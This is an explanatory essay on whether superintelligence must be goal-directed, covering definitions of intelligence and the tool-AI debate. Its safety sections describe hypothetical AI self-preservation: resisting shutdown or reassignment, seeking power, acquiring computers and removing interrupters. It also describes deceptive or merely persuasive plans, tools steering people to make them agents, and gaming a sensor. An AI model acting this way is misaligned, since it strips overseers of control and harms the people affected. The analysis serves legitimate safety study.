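# Does superintelligence require goal-directed agency?

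## What the question asks

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Many writers picture it as an agent, a system that chooses actions for their expected effects on the world, and worry about which effects it would choose. Others think a machine could surpass people at prediction, proof and design without pursuing any goal, as a pocket calculator does at long division. The two groups disagree about whether superintelligence has to be goal-directed. A goal-directed system tends to bring about a particular outcome and changes its means when circumstances change. Systems can be goal-directed to different degrees, which is part of what makes the question hard.

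People who answer yes are often defending different claims:

1. *The definitional claim.* Goals are part of what the word "superintelligence" means.
2. *The necessity claim.* Whatever the word means, no system could get to that level without goals.
3. *The incentive claim.* Developers will give their systems goals, needed or not, because systems with goals are more useful and so more profitable.

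Each claim needs its own kind of support. *On the construction of artificial general intelligence*, for instance, treats intelligence as goal-directed agents' efficiency in achieving goals. On that usage a superintelligence without goals is a contradiction, and no experiment is needed to rule it out. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* objects to measuring intelligence against a set of desires, because some desires can be satisfied without planning or memory. This dispute matters little, because a goalless machine that outperformed everyone at everything would do so whether or not we called it superintelligent. A single working counterexample would refute the necessity claim but not the incentive claim, which is a prediction about companies and laboratories. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, sees strong financial and scientific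 incentives to build ever more agent-like systems, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call doing so a natural inclination for anyone who wants AI to be more useful.

### Three flood systems

Suppose a river town owns a weather model, which we'll call the forecast printer. Each morning a forecaster starts it, and it prints the chance of heavy rain for each of the next ten days. People read the forecast and decide what to do.

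The town's engineers then connect the same model to the flood gates with one rule. The gates open if the model predicts more than 60 millimetres of rain for the next day, and otherwise they stay shut. This gate controller runs day and night, unattended.

Later the council installs a flood manager and instructs it to keep the town dry by whatever means it chooses. It can open gates, lower the reservoir days in advance, order sandbags or call the repair crew.

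The gate controller and the flood manager look alike on most days, but they respond differently when a gate jams. The gate controller sends its signal and does nothing more when the gate fails to move. The flood manager opens a different gate or calls the crew. Its response shows what *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) identifies as the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour: a goal combines with new knowledge about the world to change what the system does. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that stretching prevents it. Information about the jam could not change what the gate controller does, because its rule takes only rainfall as input.

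The forecast printer is a *tool AI*, a system that computes and displays an answer and leaves any action to people. It is also a *predictor*, a system that assigns probabilities to statements or to the next item in a sequence. An *oracle* is a system confined to answering questions, possibly at a superhuman level. The town would have a superhuman oracle if residents could ask the machine anything, from where to build a dam to why the cattle are sick, and get a better answer than any expert's. The code that connects the forecast to the gates is a *scaffold*, ordinary program code that decides when to call a model and what to do with its outputs.

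Suppose the model can also predict water levels. An engineer could then write a more capable scaffold, a loop that lists every available action, uses the model to predict how wet the streets would be after each, and carries out the one with the driest predicted result. Together, the loop and the model act as a flood manager. The model still only predicts, and the goal is in the line of code that ranks the predictions. So whether "the system" has a goal can depend on whether the term covers only the model or also the loop.

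Developers can also train the flood manager, in two basic ways. In *imitation training*, the model learns to predict what people wrote or did. Here it would learn from old logbooks to predict which lever the engineer pulled, given the state of the river. The training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its guesses match the record, mistakes included. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, this way on text, and call this first stage pretraining. In *reinforcement learning*, the system learns by trial and error. It acts in thousands of simulated storms, and the procedure makes the actions that earned a reward, in this case for dry streets, more likely next time. A trick that no engineer ever tried can earn a reward this way, though pure imitation training would count it as an error.

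### A goal in the system, or a direction in its development

"Goal-directed development" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean developing systems that have goals, or it can mean a development process that moves toward a particular outcome but produces a system without goals.

The forecast printer shows how a process can be directed at a goal while the system it improves has none. Every year the weather office tests several new versions of the model on last winter's storms and keeps the one with the smallest errors. After twenty years the forecasts are far better, but the printer still pursues no goal. The aim of reducing errors belonged to the staff, or to the selection rule if a program made the comparison.

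Even a very simple system can head toward a particular end state. A ball released on the side of a bowl settles at the bottom and returns there after a push. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) discusses the work of the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that it stays on course despite disturbances. To exclude the ball, he has to add that the system must be far from equilibrium, as living things are. A process without goals can also produce things that have them, as natural selection did with animals. A steady rise in AI performance is therefore weak evidence for or against the resulting systems being agents.

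### What counts as having a goal

Most later work starts from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer, that a system has goals when the "intentional stance" predicts its behavior well. Lancaster University's teaching notes, *The Intentional Stance*, explain the idea with a clock. One can predict the clock by applying physics to its parts (the physical stance) or by knowing what its maker designed it to do (the design stance). For some systems it works better to take the intentional stance, which means treating the system as if it had beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do whatever makes sense in light of them. Few people could predict a chess program's moves from its circuits, but an opponent can often see that it is about to go for the queen.

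Attributing a desire for dry streets to the forecast printer does not help predict what it prints. But unless we attribute that goal to the flood manager, its phone calls and sandbag orders look like unrelated events. The gate controller is a harder case. "It expects rain and wants the town dry" predicts its behaviour well enough on an ordinary day, but so does the 60-millimetre rule, and the rule also makes the right prediction when the gate is jammed. Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, sets a stricter standard. He thinks talk of goals is justified when it reveals a unity that a mechanical description would miss, as with an animal that seeks food in many ways, each triggered by different sensory inputs. The gate controller has one behaviour and one trigger, so by Bennett's standard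 attributing a goal to it adds nothing.

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. For a candidate goal, they model how a system would behave if it pursued that goal with a given level of skill and were otherwise as random as possible. They repeat this for different levels of skill, and the measure is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's real behaviour than chance does. In their example, a mouse has to turn left or right to reach cheese, and it turns the correct way 80% of the time. The best model gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always turns the correct way scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

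Like the mouse, the flood gate controller has two options. If opening the gate is best on wet days and keeping it shut is best on dry ones, and the controller's rule gets every day right, the measure gives it the full 0.69 for keeping the town dry, the same score as the perfect mouse. The flood manager can score higher only because the maximum score rises with the number of options and decisions. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, so if nobody reads the forecast printer's sheet, the printer scores zero for dry streets. It may still score well for accurate forecasts, which its output does affect.

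In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that such puzzles make it impossible to measure goal-directedness objectively. Most of a mouse's behaviour, for example, is consistent with wanting this piece of cheese or any cheese, and with wanting it now or later. They see the same difficulty for methods that look inside a system, and conclude that a score only measures how well some formal model fits the system. This ambiguity matters in practice. A flood manager that keeps the streets dry and one that keeps the street *sensor* dry behave identically until the second finds a way to lift the sensor out of the water. But this seems a better argument against naming the flood manager's exact goal than against saying that it has one and that the printer has none concerning the streets.

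Dung accepts a version of Dennett's test, but only for the lowest level of agency. In Dung's account, agency has five dimensions, and a system can be high on one and low on another. The table applies these dimensions to the flood systems.

| Dimension | Forecast printer | Gate controller | Flood manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness (seeking certain states and maintaining them) | None, or accuracy at most | Minimal at best | High, if it weighs outcomes |
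| Autonomy (starting unprompted, learning) | None | Starts unprompted, learns nothing | High, if it learns |
| Efficacy (affecting the world without human help) | None | Real but narrow | Broad |
| Planning (learned use of intermediate steps) | None | None | Days ahead |
| Intentionality (acting for reasons it can reflect on) | None | None | Open |

The qualifier in "accuracy at most" is there because Dung's account is unclear about which systems have accuracy as a goal. Dung denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, but accepts that sufficiently complex language models have the goal of predicting text accurately. The account could classify a large weather model either way.

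The condition that the system weighs outcomes matters more. Dung counts a system as highly goal-directed only if it represents how valuable each outcome is and which actions lead to it, and chooses on that basis. A system acting from habit has learned which actions tend to work, but doesn't represent what they are for. Psychologists tell the two apart in animals by making the reward unappealing and watching whether the animal keeps working for it. The town could run a similar test by moving everyone to high ground, telling the flood manager that dry streets no longer matter, and seeing whether it keeps opening gates.

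The table also shows that connecting the model to the gates gave it power over the river without making it more intelligent or giving it much of a goal. Dung holds that an agent must be at least minimally goal-directed, so the gate controller may not be an agent, but it can still flood a farm.

A third approach is to look for the goal inside the machine. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes criteria and intervention-based tests to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores goal information and keeps it stable. *For a science of layered mechanisms* gives the example of a thermostat. Its set-point is a true goal because the device represents it and acts on it. Saving fuel is only a pseudo-goal because, although the designer wanted it, nothing in the thermostat represents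 fuel.

By this standard, the gate controller stores a rainfall threshold, and only its engineers have the goal of keeping the town dry. We could test this by building a levee so high that 60 millimetres of rain is harmless. The gates would still open. The forecast printer stores a great deal about rain but no preferred amount of it. The flood manager should contain a target we can edit. If we change the protected district from the north bank to the south, the gates, sandbags and phone calls should all shift together. If only the gates shift, the apparent goal was a set of separate routines. This test is easy to run on a hand-written scaffold. In a trained network, researchers first have to find the target, and they have only begun to look. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, decodes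 a rough map, including the goal square, from the internals of a model moving around a grid.

Some theorists of biology would say that even the flood manager has no goal of its own. *A Matter of Time* (2026) defines minimal goal-directedness as an organism's bias towards whatever keeps it going, and distinguishes this from a target that a designer assigns to a machine. That definition may be right for bacteria, but it is too strict for the present question, since people living downstream would get the same flood whether or not the goal was the manager's own.

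### Why the answer matters for safety

An instrumental goal is something a system seeks because it helps with other goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would show certain "basic drives" unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things are useful for almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to seek them. For example, if an operator switches the flood manager off on Wednesday, it cannot open the gates on Thursday, so staying on helps it keep the streets dry even though nobody told it to value its own survival. If the council plans to reassign it to protecting farmland, the town will flood more often, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. More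 pumps, money and computing power would also help it prevent floods. This reasoning does not apply to the forecast printer, because the printer isn't pursuing any outcome in the world that its survival would help bring about.

Researchers disagree about how far this reasoning goes. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes the usual fear, which is that a very intelligent system will make long-term plans for a slightly wrong goal and so end up working against us. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defences of instrumental convergence and finds none that establishes a version strong enough to support the conclusion that AI would disempower humanity. The flood manager's reason to stay on doesn't guarantee that it will resist shutdown, since it could also open the gates on Wednesday and let the operator switch it off. A system without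 goals isn't necessarily safe either. Dung points out that people can use a system with little agency to harm others. A saboteur, for example, could use the forecast printer to pick the worst night to breach the levee.

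## 1965 to 2026: definitions of superintelligence, with and without goals

The definitional claim is the easiest of the three to check because the definitions are short. The oldest one that researchers still quote is from the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument that once machines surpassed people, they would go on to ever greater levels of intelligence.

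Good's definition does not mention goals. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and most of the paper is about how such circuitry might represent meaning and recall information. He brings up the machine's attitude to people only when he writes that it would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He therefore treated docility as a separate property, which the machine might lack. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, lists the intelligence explosion and the need for human-friendly goals as two separate ideas, both under 1959.

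Good's definition could still require goals, because "all the intellectual activities" presumably includes commanding an army or running a laboratory. Suppose a machine writes better battle plans than any general, but only when someone asks. It surpasses the general at planning, but whether it surpasses the general at commanding depends on whether we count the officer who reports each setback, asks for a new plan and carries it out as part of the system. Good didn't address this, and few later definitions do.

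In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network, together with its users, might "wake up". People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman themselves. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Being awake suggests consciousness, which is different from having goals. The last three routes involve people, but people have goals because they are human, not because they are superintelligent.

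Vinge expected the machines to have purposes of their own. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He presented this as a consequence of Good's definition, so it counts as a claim that superintelligence requires goal-directed agency. The analogy is weak support for that claim, because humans and rabbits both descend from animals that natural selection had given goals long before any of them was intelligent.

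Nick Bostrom's first definition, from 1998, describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He explicitly left open how anyone would build it and whether it would be conscious. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster, and might write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects and far outperforms any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals. Bostrom doesn't mention goals in any of these definitions.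 His worries about what a superintelligence would seek come from the instrumental convergence thesis, a separate argument about agents.

### The measure that starts from goals

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took the opposite approach. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for common features. They thought ten of the definitions shared the view that intelligence shows in how well an individual succeeds in dealing with an environment it does not fully know. Success implies some goal, so they concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

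Legg and Hutter's own survey includes definitions that fit their goal-based account less well. The psychologist Lewis Terman called intelligence the ability to carry on abstract thinking, and a statement signed by 52 experts lists reasoning, planning, problem-solving and learning. Legg and Hutter reply that these abilities are what allow us to achieve goals. That explains why people value reasoning, but it does not make goals part of what reasoning is. They also concede that something might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no objective at all, but set the case aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. The town's forecast printer is a difficult case for them because it has no objective concerning the river, yet anyone can check its accuracy against the rain gauge. They could answer that whoever checks the forecasts makes accuracy the goal,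 but this works only if "goal" means something much weaker than wanting the town dry.

To turn the idea into mathematics, Legg and Hutter let an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In their simplest example, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess earns a reward. The agent's overall score is:

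Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
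- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the sum, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. People who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns does well in simple environments, which carry the most weight. An agent also needs breadth to score well. IBM's Deep Blue played world-class chess but gets a very low score because it could do nothing else. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards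 would score higher.

AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier, is the imaginary agent that gets the highest possible score. At every turn it considers all the computable environments it might be in, giving simpler ones a higher starting probability and adjusting the probabilities as observations arrive. It then works through every possible future and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No program can calculate K for every environment, so no computer can run AIXI, and it serves as an upper limit.

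### A perfect predictor against a fair controller

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 3 bits. In the first, the agent predicts tomorrow's rain, and its actions don't affect the weather. In the other two, its actions change what happens next. The scores below are invented.

| Environment | Weight | Predictor | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the rain | 1/4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
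| Work the flood gates | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Manage the reservoir | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The predictor loses despite performing perfectly on the most heavily weighted task, because prediction is only one of many kinds of task in this measure. A machine that earned nothing on the other kinds could never score more than the combined weight of the prediction tasks. Legg and Hutter intended this. They criticise an earlier test, which asks the test-taker to continue letter sequences such as a, d, g, j, because the test-taker cannot influence anything, and they remark that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator".

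To do well in their playground example, an agent has to give up a small reward now for a much larger one later, which the spectator never has to do and no coin-guessing game tests. The agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for the small reward, or spend a turn climbing for no reward and then slide down for the larger one. An agent that looks only at the next reward never climbs, except by accident.

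But the ranking in the table is sensitive to the weights. If the rain task had a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/4, the predictor would win by 0.55 to 0.50. The weights depend partly on which programming language is used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a different language can reorder agents, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, and without it there is no agreed reason to use these weights.

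A scaffold, such as the river-town engineer's loop, can also improve the predictor's performance. If the loop raised the predictor's scores on the two control tasks to 0.9, the total would be 0.475, well above the controller's. That total would be the score of the predictor and loop together.

### How little "agent" means here

Legg and Hutter write that intelligence belongs to agents, but this excludes almost nothing, because they define an agent as anything that turns a history of inputs into outputs. Their examples include an algorithm that prints the digits of a mathematical constant and a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. A machine that acts at random is an agent with a low score. The gate controller and the forecast printer are also agents, and the printer's actions are the numbers it prints.

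The agent's goal comes from outside it. Whoever specifies the environment decides what earns a reward, and the agent has to find out what that is and collect it. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that there are no such rewards in the real universe. A more accurate model, they write, would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly, but they include this system in the environment for convenience. They would not want the agent to control its own rewards, because the perfect agent could then give itself the maximum.

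The score also doesn't depend on what happens inside the system. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by finding every reply in a gigantic look-up table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table could be highly intelligent by their measure, since they care only about how well something works. A planner that calculates the expected reward of each action would get the same score as a table that lists the planner's every move. The planner represents the reward and chooses by it, which Dung would count as a high degree of goal-directedness, while the table only matches inputs to outputs. Nobody could build a table that large, but the comparison shows that we can't tell from a high score alone whether a system has a goal inside it.

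A high scorer gets the reward in thousands of unfamiliar settings and must change its methods from one to the next, so it behaves as a goal-directed system would while the test lasts. But we can't infer from its score that it carries any one aim from task to task, or that it would do anything once the rewards stopped.

### Chollet's alternative

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected that skill is the wrong thing to measure. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a known task. When a person plays excellent chess we infer intelligence, because that person had to learn the game with a general-purpose mind. A chess program gives no such evidence, and the intelligence on display is that of its programmers. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which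 a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some detail, each task contributes:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when the simplest program that handled the training examples would need a lot of rewriting to handle the test. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it gains while learning. Suppose two weather-forecasting systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task of difficulty 0.5 and value 1, starting with priors of 0.1. If the first needs 0.1 units of experience, it scores 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or 2. If the second needs 0.7 units, it scores 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. The first is therefore four times as intelligent at this task, even though both forecast equally well.

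Chollet separates the "intelligent system", such as a training algorithm, from the "skill program" it produces, such as a trained network. In his view, the skill program does the task but isn't intelligent. In the river town, the weather office that improves its model every winter would have some intelligence, and the printer would have none. Chollet does assume in his mathematics that the intelligent system has the "goal" of producing highly skilled programs, but he keeps the word in quotation marks and doesn't try to model why the system should pursue it.

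Goals appear again in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the puzzle set Chollet designed to go with the definition. The test-taker sees about three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet thought that an understanding of goals, among other background knowledge, would help, because people can read some of the puzzles as the start and end of a deliberate process. A solver can use that understanding without having goals of its own.

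Chollet's formula shows that a rigorous definition of intelligence does not require an agent that pursues rewards. It is less suited to the question of superintelligence. Under the formula, a model that predicted the weather better than every meteorologist and had stopped learning would have skill but no intelligence, however much people depended on its forecasts.

### The definitions in use at Google DeepMind

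Legg and Hutter returned to the subject in a Google DeepMind report written with twelve others. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. "Artificial superintelligence" (ASI) has to be superhuman across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. That excludes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, because each excels in a single domain.

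This definition of ASI is much more demanding than Bostrom's. The system has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. On the same scale, AIXI is an upper limit that real systems can approach but never reach.

The 2007 measure provides the theoretical basis for this scale, but Genewein and colleagues write that they do not use the score literally. They define ASI by its performance, as Good and Bostrom did, and include no condition about the system's goals. They consider defining ASI as a machine so capable that human help adds nothing to its results, but decide against it, partly because readers could overlook that people would still have to use the machine to get results they find worthwhile. This reasoning describes ASI as if it were a tool, although the definition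 does not require it to remain one.

They also note theoretical work showing that AIXI's predictor could, in principle, do most of what AIXI does. The rest would be explicit planning around that predictor, much like the engineer's loop. So even the measure built on goals doesn't specify which part of the machine should contain the goal.

### Would a superhuman oracle qualify?

The definitions differ on whether a superhuman oracle would count as superintelligent if it did nothing until someone asked it a question and never acted on its answers.

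| Definition | Does the oracle qualify? | Are goals part of the meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes, if giving the best answer counts as surpassing the activity | No |
| Vinge | Yes, though he expected such a machine not to remain a tool | No |
| Bostrom | Yes, if answers cover virtually all domains of interest | No |
| Legg and Hutter | It scores well on questions and poorly where it must act | Yes, but someone else sets them |
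| Chollet | Only if it learns new skills efficiently | Only as an unexplained assumption |
| Genewein and colleagues | Yes, unless "virtually all tasks" includes acting unaided | No |

The "ifs" matter, and Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes a similar complaint about definitions of AGI. His framework grades a definition partly on whether it makes clear if a system must set its own goals. Definitions based on outperforming people get a low grade because they leave this open, so two judges could watch the same machine answer the same questions and disagree about whether prompted answers count. He gives a middling grade to the definition in OpenAI's founding charter because he considers its position on autonomy implied but unstated. That seems too harsh, since the charter's definition includes the words "highly autonomous systems". But autonomy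 need not involve much of a goal, as with the gate controller, which runs unattended all night.

Superintelligence therefore requires goals by definition only under Legg and Hutter's usage, and those goals are whatever an examiner chooses to reward. The performance definitions leave open whether superintelligence requires goals. To show that it does, one must name a task that a superintelligent machine has to do superbly and show that nothing without a goal could do it.

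## 2011 to 2016: the dispute over tool AI

In 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell was considering whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, a small research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute expected a superhuman AI to maximise a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, and wanted to find one that would be safe for people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, explained why he opposed the recommendation. He thought switching on such an agent would end in disaster with a probability above 90%, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the formula.

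He also objected that the institute had assumed that a superhuman AI would be an agent. Its supporters often referred him to Omohundro's 2008 paper on basic drives, but Omohundro defined an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. This is the definitional claim, which is not about what engineers can build.

### Calculate, then display

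Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. The software has no reason to trick anyone into taking a particular road, because it isn't trying to maximise anything by having people drive there.

In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then displays that action, along with its likely consequences and the runners-up, while an agent carries it out. He thought programmers could separate these two steps in nearly all existing software, and so could choose which kind of second step to write. IBM's quiz program Watson, for example, spoke its answers on television, but it could just as well have listed its top candidates with a score for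 each.

He had already sketched a general version in 2011, in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. The program in the exchange that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published works like this:

1. Turn the user's request into a formula that scores outcomes.
2. For each possible action, predict the outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Score each predicted outcome and remember the best action so far.
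4. Report the best action.

Apart from the last step, this is the river-town engineer's loop. In Karnofsky's version only the prediction step has to be superhuman.

Tallinn worried about that step. He asked what would stop the program from taking over more computers to answer a very hard question, such as whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Karnofsky answered that a planner must be able to estimate an action's effects without taking the action, as people do when they think before acting. The prediction step would be a calculation on the hardware the program already had. That seems right for software that only runs calculations, although it assumes that the programmers understand what the prediction step does.

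Tallinn also objected that anyone could turn a tool into an agent by connecting it to a trivial "master" program that keeps asking for the best next action and carries it out. His example was a loop that asks which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work and that the tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, but he expected even a greedy owner to prefer reading the plan to letting the machine act on its own. Tallinn put the chance at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%, that the first general AI would be a tool that had no side effects and was never used to build another kind of AI.

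Much of that estimate concerns what people would do with the tool. If Tallinn was right about the master program, the tool would be unstable, which supports the incentive claim. But the same example counts against the necessity claim, because a few lines of code can turn a predictor into a powerful agent only if the predictor was already powerful, and the predictor had no goal before someone added the loop.

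### Yudkowsky on the search for plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had argued for something like the necessity claim in 2008. In *Dreams of Friendliness* he wrote that an AI that only answers questions still "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to decide what to learn and find a good answer among a vast number of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague and objected that existing software also searches through large numbers of possibilities, yet works well as a tool.

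Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that even Google Maps does not check every route, because there are too many. It needs shortcuts to find promising ones, and for most problems nobody knows good shortcuts. People needed about thirty years of mathematics and programming to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position, and that some positions need all 20. To do better than people at problems like that, a planner would have to do original research and write new programs. So most of the intelligence and difficulty lies in considering each possible action, a step that looks simple in Karnofsky's sketch.

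It also contains much of the danger. Suppose the town asks for the cheapest way to stay dry, and the program finds that breaching a levee upstream costs almost nothing. The breach would drown a village, which the town did not mention in its request. The council would notice this in a one-line plan but might miss it in a plan with a thousand steps. *Tools versus agents* argues that a harmful plan would be an unlabelled list of instructions to run this algorithm, fund that laboratory and email a certain politician, and people would depend on the tool's own summary to judge it. Yudkowsky's example was a DNA sequence that supposedly codes for a protein that cures cancer, which nobody could verify by reading the sequence. If the programmers tell the tool to prefer plans that users find convincing, it will search for convincing explanations, whether or not they are true.

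Karnofsky answered that software developers already deal with calculations too long for anyone to follow. They build displays that show the reasons for a result, then test and correct those displays. His design also separates the display step from the search, and the program is instructed to show the plan but not to get anyone to accept it. This is a good answer to the worry about deliberate deception, but a weaker one to the worry about the village, because nobody knows how to write a program that reliably picks out what people would care about in a plan they don't understand.

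None of this shows that the planner has a goal about the town. If the council rejects the levee plan, the program doesn't look for another way to get the levee breached. Yudkowsky's 2012 argument therefore shows that a tool can be dangerous, which is different from all three claims.

Yudkowsky's evidence about software does bear on the incentive claim. Karnofsky had said that practically all software can run as a tool and usually does. Yudkowsky replied that we notice the programs that make suggestions because they are the ones we interact with. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's approval. But most of these programs are no more goal-directed than the flood gate controller.

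### Armstrong on the plan to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a good enough tool AI would recommend being turned into an agent. The tool has to find the best plan using whatever its owner has, including money, energy, influence and the AI itself, which may be more effective than all the rest. So for almost any goal, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and the more capable the AI is, the better this plan becomes. The conversion could also be an unstated side effect of a complicated plan, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool so often, and follow it so closely, that it was effectively in charge.

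One commenter replied that a tool told to do a limited job and then stop would not set up an agent, because the agent would not stop. Armstrong answered, correctly, that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop limits how long the tool runs, but not what the plan contains. Karnofsky had already given Tallinn a better reply than the commenter's when he said that the program could suggest rewriting itself but could not do it. If the town's printer prints a recommendation to connect the printer to the gates, the council can read it and say no.

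The word "want" in Armstrong's title is misleading, since the printer gains nothing from being connected. He adds that the tool might hide this part of its plan, depending on the preferences its programmers gave it, but Karnofsky's tool has no such preferences. Without them, the tool only gives advice, and that advice is good only if an agent would do the job better than a tool whose plans people carry out. Armstrong assumes that it would, which is the main premise of the incentive claim, and adds that a competent adviser would tell us so.

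### Bostrom on oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted possible systems into four "castes", which the reading guide *Superintelligence 15* lists as oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. A genie carries out one command, such as keeping the town's market square dry tonight, and then waits for the next. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate, such as running the whole valley. A tool is software not designed to be an agent. Bostrom noted that narrow superhuman oracles already exist, such as pocket calculators. He also thought, much as Tallinn had argued, that anyone able to build a good general oracle could probably build another kind of generally capable AI.

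Bostrom's objection to tool AI starts with a programmer who writes down what counts as success and leaves the software to find a solution. With a weak search, this is routine programming. A powerful search can cause trouble in two ways. It may find a solution that meets the written criterion but that nobody would have wanted. It may also cause harm while it is still running, because a sophisticated search has to plan where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing time. It might then find a plan that begins with getting more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt it. If the software acts on that plan, the result could be a catastrophe, even though the programmer asked only for an answer.

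Bostrom concluded that tools may only seem safe. He thought that if agent-like behaviour can appear in a tool by accident, it would be better to build an agent deliberately, so that programmers can more easily see the criteria it uses.

Others had already raised the problem of data collection with Karnofsky, and he had an answer to this too. His tool treats its data as fixed. If more data would help, it reports what to collect and why, and people decide whether to collect it. They could later let it collect particular kinds of data without their approval, once experience showed that this was safe. Under this rule, a search could still produce Bostrom's plan to acquire more computers, but the tool would only display the plan, not carry it out.

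The disagreement is about the step from finding a plan to acting on it. Every search acts in a small way by allocating its own computing time. Bostrom's scenario requires this internal control to extend to other people's computers, but he doesn't show that it must. He does show that "it only calculates" is an inadequate safety case, because whether software can reach other machines depends on its access to them, not on whether its designers call it a tool. His argument partly supports the claim that superintelligence requires goal-directed agency. It gives a reason to expect planning inside any powerful problem-solver, but not a lasting aim in the outside world.

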